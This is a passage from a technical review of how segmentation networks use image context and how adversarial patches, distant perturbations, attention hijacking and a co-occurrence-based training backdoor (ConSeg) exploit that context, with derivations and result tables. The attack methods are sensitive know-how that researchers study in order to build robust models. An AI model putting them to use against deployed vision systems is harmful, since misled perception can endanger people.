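$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\;\lambda\|S\|_1+\frac{\|R\odot\max\big(p_c(x)-p_c(x_S),\,0\big)\|_1}{\|R\|_1}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class c at each pixel. The first term charges a price λ for every bit of context restored. The second is the average loss of probability inside the object, and it falls to zero once the network is at least as confident as it was with the full image.

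For example, suppose that hiding the surroundings lowers the probability of "rider" from 0.9 to 0.5, and that each restored cell of the mask adds a penalty of 0.01. If restoring the ten cells that cover the bicycle brings the probability back to 0.9, the sum of lost probability and penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Restoring ten more cells that cover a wall would add 0.1 to the penalty without raising the probability, so they stay hidden. On Cityscapes the mask has only 16 × 32 cells. With a finer mask, the search could find patterns that act like adversarial noise rather than meaningful context.

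Hoyer and colleagues first tested grid saliency on synthetic images with a known context bias, because nobody knows how much a network truly relies on context in real photographs. They placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. U-Nets trained on these images segmented that digit worse when the textures were random, which confirmed that they had learned the bias. Grid saliency placed over 90% of the restored context in the half with the biased texture. Three gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the score, did about as well as guessing (50%).

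The test also showed that the saliency method finds context that supports a label but misses context that counts against it. When the planted texture belonged to the digit nine, the networks also got worse at segmenting fours, but the saliency maps did not show this effect.

Hoyer and colleagues then applied the method to DeepLabv3+, an extension of DeepLabv3 with a decoder, on the Cityscapes validation images. For riders and pedestrians, the restored context was distributed as follows:

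| True class | Predicted class | Images | Share on bicycles | Share on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% |

The network evidently uses bicycles to tell riders from pedestrians. This is sensible, since a rider is a person on a vehicle, but it can cause mistakes. In one image, the network labelled the upper body of a pedestrian pushing a stroller as a rider, and the restored context included the stroller's handles, which resemble those of a bicycle. A photograph from another dataset shows the effect of context more directly. The network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but the label changed to cow when the researchers hid the surroundings.

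These percentages show which context matters when the network needs some. They don't measure how often it needs any, because they exclude cases where the object alone was enough, as it often was for large cars and pedestrians. A saliency map shows that a piece of context is sufficient to restore a label, but another piece might have worked equally well. Hoyer and colleagues also note that the maps often contain more than the network needs.

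### The same question for transformers

The networks in both studies were convolutional. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, ran a related test on ten image encoders, most of them transformers. They averaged an encoder's features over the area of an object and used the result to search about 845,000 objects from the COCO dataset for one of the same class. Then they painted everything outside the object grey and repeated the search, averaging over the same area. If an encoder's features did not depend on context, the second search would have been just as accurate as the first.

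The ten encoders kept only 28% to 67% of their accuracy. ViT-L, a transformer, kept 59%, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of similar size, kept 66%. So a network can rely on context without attention, though the transformer relied on it somewhat more. Object size made a much larger difference. On average, the encoders kept 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of objects and 80% on the largest third. Showing a thin ring of the original image around the object barely helped, which suggests that the useful context lay farther out.

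Meivar and Avidan also found that, when a search failed, the grey background had made the features more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of the object's own class. Part of the loss may therefore come from the misleading new background rather than the missing context. The same objection applies to grid saliency, which also hides the surroundings behind a plain colour, but much less to inpainting. The test also measures features rather than labels, and a segmentation network trained to draw boundaries between objects may give correct labels even when its features have shifted.

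### Removing the context modules

A third approach changes the network instead of the image. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother removed or exchanged parts of DeepLabv3+ and retrained each variant on clean images, over 100 networks in total. They tested the networks on images with natural corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Every corruption affected the whole image; a later section covers corruptions of a small area.

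Their reference network has ASPP, the module with parallel dilated convolutions, but no global average. One variant replaces ASPP with a Dense Prediction Cell, a module that an automated search had selected for its accuracy on clean images. These are some of the results on Cityscapes with their largest encoder, Xception-71:

| mIoU (%) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
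| Reference | 78.6 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| Without ASPP | 73.9 | 18.5 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| Without dilated convolutions in the encoder | 77.9 | 7.7 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Dense Prediction Cell instead of ASPP | 78.8 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| Global average added | 78.6 | 9.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 |

The relation between context and robustness depends on the network component and the type of corruption. Removing ASPP lowered accuracy on clean and foggy images but raised it under Gaussian noise, while removing the encoder's dilated convolutions halved accuracy under the same noise. Adding a global average made no difference on clean images, helped a little with blur and hurt with noise. The noise results deserve less weight because all of these networks scored below 20% mIoU, at which point they have practically failed.

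The effect of the global average also depends on the dataset. On Pascal VOC, it improved accuracy for every encoder, on clean images and on most kinds of corrupted ones. The supplement to *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) also reports how much accuracy the networks lose relative to clean images, and by that measure the advantage mostly disappears. The average seems to have made the networks more accurate in general rather than less sensitive to corruption. The supplement attributes the difference between the datasets to the small number of objects in VOC photographs.

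Each variant differs from the reference in one component, so differences in accuracy are due to that component. The variant without ASPP loses 4.7 points on clean Cityscapes images, but this loss doesn't measure how much the original network relied on distant pixels. ASPP adds layers and several scales as well as access to distant pixels, and the rest of the network can learn to compensate for its absence. Kamann and Rother's corruption results can't measure reliance on distant pixels either, because the corruptions, like whole-image attacks, also alter the object itself.

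### Exploiting co-occurrence during training

Someone who can tamper with the training data can turn learned co-occurrence into a backdoor. A backdoored network works normally until a trigger appears in the image, and then it labels one class (the victim class) as another (the target class). An earlier attack, FGBA, relabelled the victim class in some of the training images. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, argue that this works poorly because the false labels contradict what the network has learned about surroundings. For example, if riders are relabelled as road, the network sees "road" in places and next to objects where road does not normally appear.

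ConSeg changes the labels of the victim's area to include traces of the classes that usually occur near the target class. The area then resembles the target's normal context, so the false labels fit better. The trigger is an ordinary object from the dataset, such as a motorcycle, which makes it less conspicuous than an artificial pattern.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the attack on three convolutional architectures, including DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet. They report that its success rate was on average 15.55 percentage points higher than FGBA's, although the individual results they list give an average lead closer to 14 points. Its lead over IBA, an attack with an artificial trigger, was 3.95 points and came mostly from one of the three datasets.

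The comparison with FGBA involves different triggers as well as different labels. A more informative experiment left out only the co-occurring classes, which lowered the success rate in every architecture. So the added labels help the attack, but it is less certain that context is the reason. They change the training labels inside the victim's area but not the image around it. To confirm that context is the reason, one would have to add the same number of labels from unrelated classes and show that the attack gains less.

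## Why does a change in one place alter the labels in another?

Nakka and Salzmann attribute their indirect attacks to the larger receptive fields of networks that use context, which let a perturbation reach more distant regions. But a pixel inside the receptive field may have almost no influence on a label. An attack's success also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the altered pixels and how large the margin is.

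### From derivatives to flipped labels

Let $f_j^c$ be the logit for class c at output pixel j, and let $x_i$ be one input value, for example the red component of a pixel. The derivative $\partial f_j^c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. It is zero if $x_i$ lies outside the receptive field. For a small perturbation δ inside the mask M, the effects add up:

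$$\Delta f_j^c \approx \sum_{i:\,M_i=1}\frac{\partial f_j^c}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Under an l-infinity budget ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative. All terms then have the same sign, which gives the largest possible change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|\Delta f_j^c| \approx \varepsilon\sum_{i:\,M_i=1}\left|\frac{\partial f_j^c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

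*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for the loss of an image classifier. Under an l2 budget, the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives replaces the sum.

If $m_j$ is the margin at pixel j, the attacker can expect to flip its label when

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i:\,M_i=1}\left|\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_i}\right| > m_j$$

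A patch of 51 × 102 pixels has 15,606 colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit changes a distant pixel's margin by only 0.001, and that an attack can change each value by at most 0.03. Together, the changes can lower the margin by 15,606 × 0.001 × 0.03, or about 0.47. This is enough to change the label of a pixel with a margin of 0.3, but not one with a margin of 2. If the signs of the noise were random, most of the effects would cancel and the margin would typically change by about 0.004. This is why Xie and colleagues' noise stopped working once they shuffled it.

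The calculation assumes that the derivatives stay constant as the image changes. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) lists three conditions that together make a classifier robust: a large gap between the current loss and the loss at which the label changes, small gradients, and a small error in the first-order approximation. The inequality covers only the gap and the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, but they studied barely visible noise on classifiers. The approximation is less reliable for a visible patch, which changes pixels far more.

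*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that margins matter in segmentation. It uses confidence, meaning the probability of the most likely class. Confidence rises with the margin, and with only two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of about 1.4. An attack aimed only at correctly labelled pixels with a confidence of 1 had minimal effect.

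Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, in untrained classifiers made of fully connected or convolutional layers, the sum of absolute derivatives over the whole image depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the architecture. In their experiments, the dependence on the number of inputs persisted after training. If something similar holds for segmentation networks, context modules may shift part of a network's sensitivity from nearby pixels to distant ones without making it much more sensitive overall. That shift would hardly matter for an attack on the whole image, but it could determine whether an indirect attack succeeds.

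### Convolution: influence fades with distance

In a stack of convolutions, a signal can take many paths from an input pixel to an output pixel. The derivative of the output pixel with respect to the input pixel is the sum, over these paths, of the product of the weights along each path. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have many paths to the output, while pixels at the edge have very few.

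Consider a single row of pixels and four layers, each with a window three pixels wide and equal weights of 1/3. The receptive field is nine pixels wide, and 81 paths lead to the output. They start from the nine pixels as follows:

1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1

The central pixel therefore has 19 times as much influence as either outermost pixel. In two dimensions the ratios multiply, so it has 361 times as much influence as a corner pixel.

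As the number of layers grows, this distribution approaches a Gaussian curve. For n layers with equal weights and a window of width k, Luo and colleagues give its standard deviation as

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 3 × 3 windows and 20 layers, σ is 3.7 pixels, while the theoretical receptive field extends 20 pixels to each side. With 80 layers, σ is 7.3 pixels and the theoretical field extends 80 pixels to each side. Quadrupling the number of layers thus quadruples the theoretical field's width but only doubles the effective field's. In tests on artificial networks, the effective field grew as the number of layers raised to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

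Luo and colleagues also measured a ResNet before and after training it to segment street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Training increased the diameter of its effective receptive field from about 100 pixels to almost 150, evidently by strengthening the influence of more distant pixels. Most of the theoretical field, which was 505 pixels wide, still had little effect.

These figures allow a rough estimate for an indirect attack. Luo and colleagues, in tests on artificial networks, counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its derivative was more than 4.55% of the central pixel's. If the same cut-off applies to the CamVid network and influence follows a Gaussian curve, a pixel 75 pixels from the centre has 4.55% of the central pixel's influence, and one 150 pixels away has about 0.0004%. A patch of 51 × 102 pixels, all at a distance of 75, would have as much influence as 237 central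 pixels. At a distance of 150, it would have about 2% of the influence of one central pixel.

The first figure shows that a label is not safe from changes beyond the edge of the effective field, because thousands of weak influences add up. The second figure is less certain. The proof describes the overall shape of the distribution, and individual points can deviate from the curve, especially far from the centre. It also assumes that all layers use the same weights or, for random weights, the same variance, and it covers activation functions only under further simplifications. Real derivatives also depend on the image, and an attacker needs only one image in which a distant influence is unusually strong.

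Some components change the rate of decay. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, replacing 3 of 15 convolutions with strided or dilated ones enlarged the effective receptive field considerably. Skip connections make it smaller because they add short paths that give nearby pixels more weight.

### Pooling: every position gets the same share

In a network like ParseNet, as the section on architectures explained, the logits have a local part and a global part. With h for the feature vectors and N for the number of positions on the feature map, they are

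$$f_j = A\,h_j + B\,g + b,\qquad g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}h_k$$

The derivative with respect to an input value $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}=A\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}+\frac{B}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The term with A is the influence through ordinary convolutions, which fades with the distance between i and j. The term with B depends only on how strongly $x_i$ affects the feature map as a whole, mostly at positions near i. Because this term does not contain j, every output pixel receives its influence equally, however far it is from the altered pixel.

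Dividing by N makes the influence of a single position small, so the attacker has to alter many positions or alter a few of them a great deal. Here is an illustrative example with invented feature values and weights:

1. An image of 512 × 1024 pixels at stride 8 has a feature map of 64 × 128, or 8,192, cells.
2. A patch of 51 × 102 pixels covers about 81 of these cells, or 1% of the map.
3. Suppose that the patch raises a channel by 50 in each of these cells. The global average of that channel then rises by 50 × 81/8,192, or about 0.5.
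4. Suppose that 100 channels shift in this way, and that each has a weight of 0.05 in the logit for "road". The logit for "road" then rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 at every pixel of the image.

Any pixel where "road" scored less than 2.5 below the leading class is now labelled road, unless the patch also raised the leading class's score.

PSPNet also averages over finer grids, where the patch makes up a larger share of each average that it touches:

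| Grid | Cells per bin | Patch's share if it lies inside one bin | Patch's share if it is at the centre of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 8,192 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 × 2 | 2,048 | 4% | 1% in each of four bins |
| 3 × 3 | 910 | 9% | 9% in one bin |
| 6 × 6 | 228 | 36% | 9% in each of four bins |

A patch inside a single bin of the 6 × 6 grid makes up more than a third of that bin's average and can largely determine it. The patch's effect on PSPNet should therefore be strongest nearby and level off at a lower value farther away. A patch at the centre of the image straddles four bins of this grid, so it has only a quarter as much influence on each.

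A shift of 50 is plausible because patches produce unusually large values. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 image classifier with patches covering 3% of the image. This classifier averages over all positions, which is equivalent to averaging a separate set of logits from each position. On ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten classes, the patch raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%, but the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the images. Over 40% of the positions still favoured the correct class, but the patch had created such large logits for the wrong class that they dominated the average.

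Xiang and colleagues did not limit how much the pixels inside the patch could change. The effect can be much smaller with a limit. Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch, at 51 × 102 pixels, changed only 3% of PSPNet's labels on Cityscapes, compared with 2% of an FCN's. So either the patch shifted the averages much less than in the example, or most pixels had margins large enough to keep their labels despite the shift.

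The example also leaves out several parts of a real network:

- The receptive field of each cell is larger than the cell itself, so the patch affects more than 81 cells. This makes the attack stronger.
- Because of ParseNet's rescaling, a patch can change the direction of the global vector but can't make it arbitrarily long.
- PSPNet applies further convolutions and activation functions after pooling. They may block the shift at some positions and amplify it at others.
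- The attacker usually wants to keep some labels, but in ParseNet a shift large enough to turn cars into road may also turn buildings into road. A selective attack then works only if the cars have smaller margins than the pixels around them. The finer grids and later layers of PSPNet give the attacker more control.

### Attention: the attacker can enlarge the share

Because attention computes its weights from the image, an attacker can change them. If a small change dδ alters both the weights $a_{jk}$ and the values $v_k$, the product rule gives the change in the output at position j:

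$$dz_j=\sum_k a_{jk}\,dv_k+\sum_k v_k\,da_{jk}$$

The sum with $dv_k$ works like pooling because the patch changes the information it contributes, and each position receives that information in proportion to the existing weights. The sum with $da_{jk}$ has no counterpart in pooling because the patch cannot change its own weight in pooling.

The softmax makes this second effect very uneven. Suppose that a query has the same similarity score with all 8,192 keys, so that each key has a weight of 0.012%. Now the attacker raises the score of one key and leaves the others alone:

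| Increase in score | Weight of that key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.24% |
| 6 | 4.7% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | 95% |

An increase of 9 gives the key a weight of $e^9/(e^9+8{,}191)$, or about one half. Half of the information at the query's position now comes from a single cell, roughly 4,000 times its original share. With fewer keys, a smaller increase is enough, such as 6.2 for the 512 keys of the SegFormer example in the section on architectures.

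At the start, the attention weight rises by only about 0.012 percentage points per unit of score, so a first-order estimate predicts a weight of about 0.12% after the score increases by 9. The true weight is about 400 times larger. A small derivative is therefore weak evidence that an attention layer is safe.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied this problem in transformers for image classification and object detection. They compared the two sums above on a natural image and found that the gradient through the weights was typically about one-twentieth the size of the gradient through the values. Projected gradient descent follows the larger gradient, so it mostly changes the values and barely changes the weights. They concluded that earlier researchers had probably overestimated the robustness of transformers because they used standard attacks.

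For the attack to affect the whole image, one key has to attract the queries of many positions. Lovisotto and colleagues explain that in many attention layers, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another, far from the first. If the attacker moves one key towards the queries, that key can become the most similar one for nearly all of them.

In tests with random data, the attacker could change one input and had to make at least 95% of the queries give that input an attention weight of at least 0.99. The attack needed a smaller perturbation when the projection matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the inputs' average was farther from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. For example, the largest singular value of a matrix measures how much it can stretch a vector. For the matrix that determines the attention scores in the first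 layer of the transformer ViT-B, this value was 0.8 before training and 61 after.

Their attack, called Attention-Fool, adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards high similarity between the queries and the key at the patch. It uses the scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not vanish. In the classification tests, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner covered 0.5% of the image, or 0.17% for the larger inputs of ViT-B-384:

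| Accuracy (%) | No patch | Standard attack | Best result with Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 |

The attack on the weights helped a lot against ViT-B-384 but only a little against the DeiT models, which are also transformers. The standard attack removed nearly all of ViT-B's accuracy without the new objective. The comparison with the ResNet also depends on where the patch is placed. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a convolutional network.

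Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment on DETR, an object detector with a convolutional network followed by a transformer, is closer to an indirect attack. The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and was meant to make the detector miss the objects. They ignored all objects and detections that lay mostly under the patch. For the version with a ResNet-101, mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 54.4 without a patch, 31.8 under the standard attack, and 2.1 when the attack included the attention term.

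Attacking only the attention scores in the first transformer layer, without including the detector's output in the objective, also reduced precision to 2.1. In this network, then, capturing the attention was enough to hide nearly every object in the image. The version with a ResNet-50 kept a precision of 21.0 under the combined attack and 29.5 under the attack on the scores alone, so the effect varies even between closely related detectors. The tests used 100 images, and they do not show how much of a segmentation network's label map would change, because such a network has to label every position rather than find a limited number of objects.

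Attention is also mathematically harder to bound than pooling. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. An average has this property because it never changes by more than the largest change in any of its inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz continuous.

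The problem occurs even when every feature is a single number. Suppose a query has the value 0, and its score for each key is the product of the query's value, the key's value and a constant *a*. All scores are then 0, so all weights are equal. If the query changes slightly, its output changes at a rate that includes the term *a* times the variance of the values. This rate has no upper limit because the variance has none.

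The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that bounds exist only for inputs of limited size, and grow with the size of the inputs and the number of positions. Pixel values have a limited range and networks normalise their features, so a trained network has some bound, but it may be far too loose to guarantee that a label stays the same.

Most attention layers in segmentation networks add their output to the original feature. This may limit the damage, because position j keeps its own information even if all its attention goes to the patch. The networks also compute several sets of attention weights in parallel, and the attacker may not control all of them.

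### Context can also absorb a change

The same connections that make it possible to attack a car's label from the street can also make the label harder to attack through the car itself. Suppose the car contributes 0.5 to the margin of a car pixel and the surrounding street contributes another 2. An attacker who alters only the car then has to overcome a margin of 2.5 instead of 0.5.

Context also corrects local errors in ordinary images. One of Liu and colleagues' networks labelled most of a cat as a bird until they added the global average. Averaging also cancels most random noise. If each of 8,192 positions has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.01. An attacker avoids this cancellation by making all the errors point in the same direction.

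In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested patches on segmentation networks and found that those with wider effective receptive fields were more vulnerable. This seems to contradict an earlier study of image classifiers, in which limiting attention to a local area made them less robust to noise over the whole image. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a classifier can use information from elsewhere when noise disrupts the most important area, while a segmentation network has to label every pixel, so a patch can disturb many more labels. The two studies differ in both the task and the type of attack, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters more.

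Song and colleagues argue that segmentation networks use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to correct local errors, and that this weakens attacks. They call the effect perturbation smoothing. As evidence, they report that an attack that tried to change only the labels of foreground objects was more effective than one that tried to change all labels.

This result fits their explanation but does little to confirm it. Foreground objects are often small, so an attack on all labels mostly targets background pixels. But mIoU weights all classes equally, and 20 of the 21 classes in Pascal VOC are foreground objects. An attack that concentrates on these classes would therefore lower mIoU more, even in a network that used no context. One could isolate the effect of smoothing by altering only the object and comparing networks with and without a context module.

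Song and colleagues designed their attack, EroSeg, to overcome the smoothing:

1. It starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8.
2. It computes noise for the whole image that raises the loss at these pixels, giving foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels a weight of 0.3.
3. It raises the confidence threshold with every iteration, to 0.91, then 0.96 and so on, so that the attack gradually includes more stable pixels.

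The attack is described as spreading the perturbation from vulnerable pixels to their neighbours, but the threshold depends only on confidence, and the formula has no term for distance. Low-confidence pixels often lie along the edges of objects, so the attack may well spread inwards from there, but the method doesn't require it to.

With a budget of 8/255, EroSeg reduced the mIoU of DeepLabv3 and PSPNet on Pascal VOC to below 3% after ten iterations. It was stronger than four other attacks at every number of iterations tested, from 3 to 50. Both networks have context modules, so smoothing gave them little protection. Even ordinary projected gradient descent with ten iterations reduced DeepLabv3's mIoU from 76.2% to 8.6%.

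They also used EroSeg for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. These are the results for DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC, with seven attack iterations during training:

| mIoU (%) | Clean images | Gradient descent, 10 iterations | Gradient descent, 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.23 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| Training with projected gradient descent | 65.84 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
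| Training with RP-PGD | 69.28 | 39.06 | 26.01 |
| Training with EroSeg | 71.49 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

Nearly all of the added robustness comes from adversarial training itself. Song and colleagues report that networks trained with EroSeg averaged 34.00% under attack, compared with a mean of 31.53% for four existing methods. EroSeg's lead over RP-PGD, the best of the four, is a little over one percentage point. EroSeg also preserved more accuracy on clean images in this comparison, but this could come from the choice of pixels or the extra weight on the foreground as easily as from overcoming the smoothing effect of context.

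## How far does a small local change reach in each architecture?

Nakka and Salzmann attacked five trained networks in the same way, moving the noise farther and farther from its targets. In street scenes, noise at least 100 pixels away from every vehicle and person can still relabel most of their pixels in PSPNet and PSANet, but it has almost no effect in a plain FCN.

### Noise anywhere outside the objects

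The tests used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture. The attack could alter pixels in the eleven static classes, such as road, building and sky. Its goal was to make the network label all pixels in the eight dynamic classes, such as car, bus and person, as the nearest static class.

Four of the networks were FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet. The fifth was DRN, a ResNet that widens its receptive field with dilated convolutions but has no global pooling or attention. The last four columns give the attack success rate for different l-infinity limits, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1:

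| Network | ResNet layers | Clean mIoU | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 50 | 0.66 | 5% | 29% | 55% | 61% |
| DRN | 22 | 0.64 | 6% | 56% | 84% | 86% |
| DANet | 101 | 0.67 | 5% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| PSPNet | 50 | 0.73 | 12% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| PSANet | 50 | 0.72 | 14% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

The limit of 0.01 is the most informative because the change is invisible, at about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, yet the results differ clearly between networks. At higher limits, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet all reach the 90% at which the attack stopped, so we can't rank them from the table.

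The early stop also meant that networks that resisted longer faced stronger noise. FCN kept more of its labels than the three networks with global context, even though it faced stronger noise. In the last column, the largest change averaged 0.40 for FCN and 0.15 to 0.20 for the other three, according to the supplement to Nakka and Salzmann's preprint.

Even so, FCN lost 61% of its object pixels at the highest limit. In this test the altered area bordered the objects, so many object pixels were close to altered ones. An attack on nearby pixels doesn't require global context.

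### Noise at a distance

To rule out such short-range effects, Nakka and Salzmann then left a strip of untouched pixels around every dynamic object. These are the success rates for strips at least 50, 100 and 150 pixels wide, in images 512 pixels high and 1024 wide:

| Network | l-infinity, 50 | l-infinity, 100 | l-infinity, 150 | l2, 50 | l2, 100 | l2, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
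| DRN | 22% | 3% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| DANet | 81% | 43% | 10% | 71% | 26% | 7% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 60% | 23% | 73% | 23% | 0% |
| PSANet | 71% | 65% | 47% | 75% | 66% | 44% |

The attack's success rate on FCN drops to 2% at 50 pixels. The theoretical receptive field of FCN's ResNet-50 is much wider than that, so the change still reaches those pixels, but too weakly to alter their labels. This fits the Gaussian decay that Luo and colleagues found for stacked convolutions. DRN's dilated convolutions extend the reach somewhat, but hardly beyond 100 pixels. Only the networks with attention or whole-image pooling remain vulnerable at that distance.

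Many pixels that did not take the attacker's label still changed to another wrong label. Under the l-infinity attack at 100 pixels, the share of object pixels that lost their original label was 97% for PSANet, 86% for PSPNet and 53% for DANet, compared with 5% for DRN and 0% for FCN. At 150 pixels, the share was still 75% for PSANet and 35% for PSPNet. An attacker can therefore disrupt labels at a greater distance than they can control them.

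The perturbations in the distance test were visible, although Nakka and Salzmann call their perturbations imperceptible. The nominal l-infinity limit was 0.5, half the brightness range. At 100 pixels, the largest change averaged between 0.25 (PSANet) and 0.44 (DRN), or roughly 64 to 112 brightness levels, which is at least twice the level that Arnab and colleagues call conspicuous. The table therefore shows how far a strong, visible change can reach, and an invisible one would presumably reach less far.

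The area available to the attacker also shrank as the strip grew wider. When the strip widened from 50 to 150 pixels, the Euclidean length of the noise against FCN fell from 43 to 22, while its largest value stayed at 0.38. If the typical change per pixel also stayed the same, the attacker could change only about a quarter as many pixels with the wider strip.

The success rates for PSPNet and DANet fall steeply between 100 and 150 pixels, even though a global average gives a distant pixel as much influence as a near one and DANet's attention formula doesn't include distance. The smaller area could explain part of the fall, as could PSPNet's finer grids, which carry signals only within their own part of the image. PSANet's success rate fell much less with the same loss of area, so the type of context seems to matter as well.

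The l2 results for PSPNet are doubtful. The published table lists 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, but the supplement to the preprint lists 56% and 20% for the same test. The published entry for 100 pixels also has exactly the same success rate and mIoU as the l-infinity entry for 150 pixels, which suggests a copying error. With the supplement's figures, PSPNet's results are almost the same under both budgets and no longer fall to 0% at 150 pixels. Attacks still reach farther in PSANet, with 45% at 150 pixels.

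Another problem with the l2 test is that the attack evidently used larger steps, or more of them, than stated. The stated 100 steps of 0.08 can add up to a length of at most 8, but the average length of the noise was 9.4 to 12.6, depending on the network and the distance. The l2 results at a distance are therefore not directly comparable with those for noise next to the objects. The l-infinity results don't have this problem.

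### Searching for the most effective place

An attacker with only a small area to alter will want to choose it well. Nakka and Salzmann automated this choice by dividing the permitted area into patches, with a mask $M_t$ for each patch, and solving

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda_2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2+\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2+J(\delta)$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's usual objective. The term with $\lambda_1$ keeps the noise small overall. The term with $\lambda_2$, called group sparsity, penalizes spreading the noise over many patches. For example, noise with a length of 5 in one patch adds 5 to the sum. If the attacker splits it between two patches, with lengths 3 and 4, the total length is still 5 because 3² + 4² = 5², but the sum rises to 7. The search therefore removes noise from patches that contribute little.

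The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the static area into patches of 60 × 120 pixels.
2. Solve the problem with a high price for each patch ($\lambda_2$ = 100).
3. Keep only the patches with the most noise, until they make up a chosen share of the static area.
4. Set $\lambda_2$ to 0 and optimise the noise again inside these patches.

These are the success rates when the attack could use between 25% and 5% of the static area:

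| Network | 25% of the area | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| DANet | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
| PSPNet | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |

When the attack changed 5% of the area it was allowed to alter, it relabelled 44% of the object pixels in PSANet, compared with 1% in FCN. That area excludes the dynamic objects, which cover roughly 14% of these images, so the 5% amounts to about three patches, or 4% of the image.

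Nakka and Salzmann conclude that a small sticker could make cars and pedestrians disappear from the label map. That goes beyond their experiment, which optimised the noise separately for each digital image and did not require it to survive printing or a change of viewpoint. The search measures how small an altered area can be. It had no minimum distance and could choose patches right next to the cars, so only the distance test shows how far the effect can travel.

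On Pascal VOC, the attack altered the background to relabel the objects. For the same four shares of the area, the success rates were 32%, 27%, 22% and 12% for FCN, and 68%, 77%, 80% and 69% for PSANet. PSANet's rate rose as the area shrank from 25% to 10%. The larger area contained every patch of the smaller one, so an ideal attack would have done at least as well with it. The optimisation evidently missed the best noise in some cases, so a better attack might reach higher rates.

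### One patch for all images

The noise in the previous tests was different for every image. Nakka and Salzmann trained their universal patches on 100 Cityscapes images and tested them on 400 others. They had tried to learn the best position too, but the training was unstable, so they fixed the patch at the centre. The table shows the share of all labels that changed:

| Network | Patch covers 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
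|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

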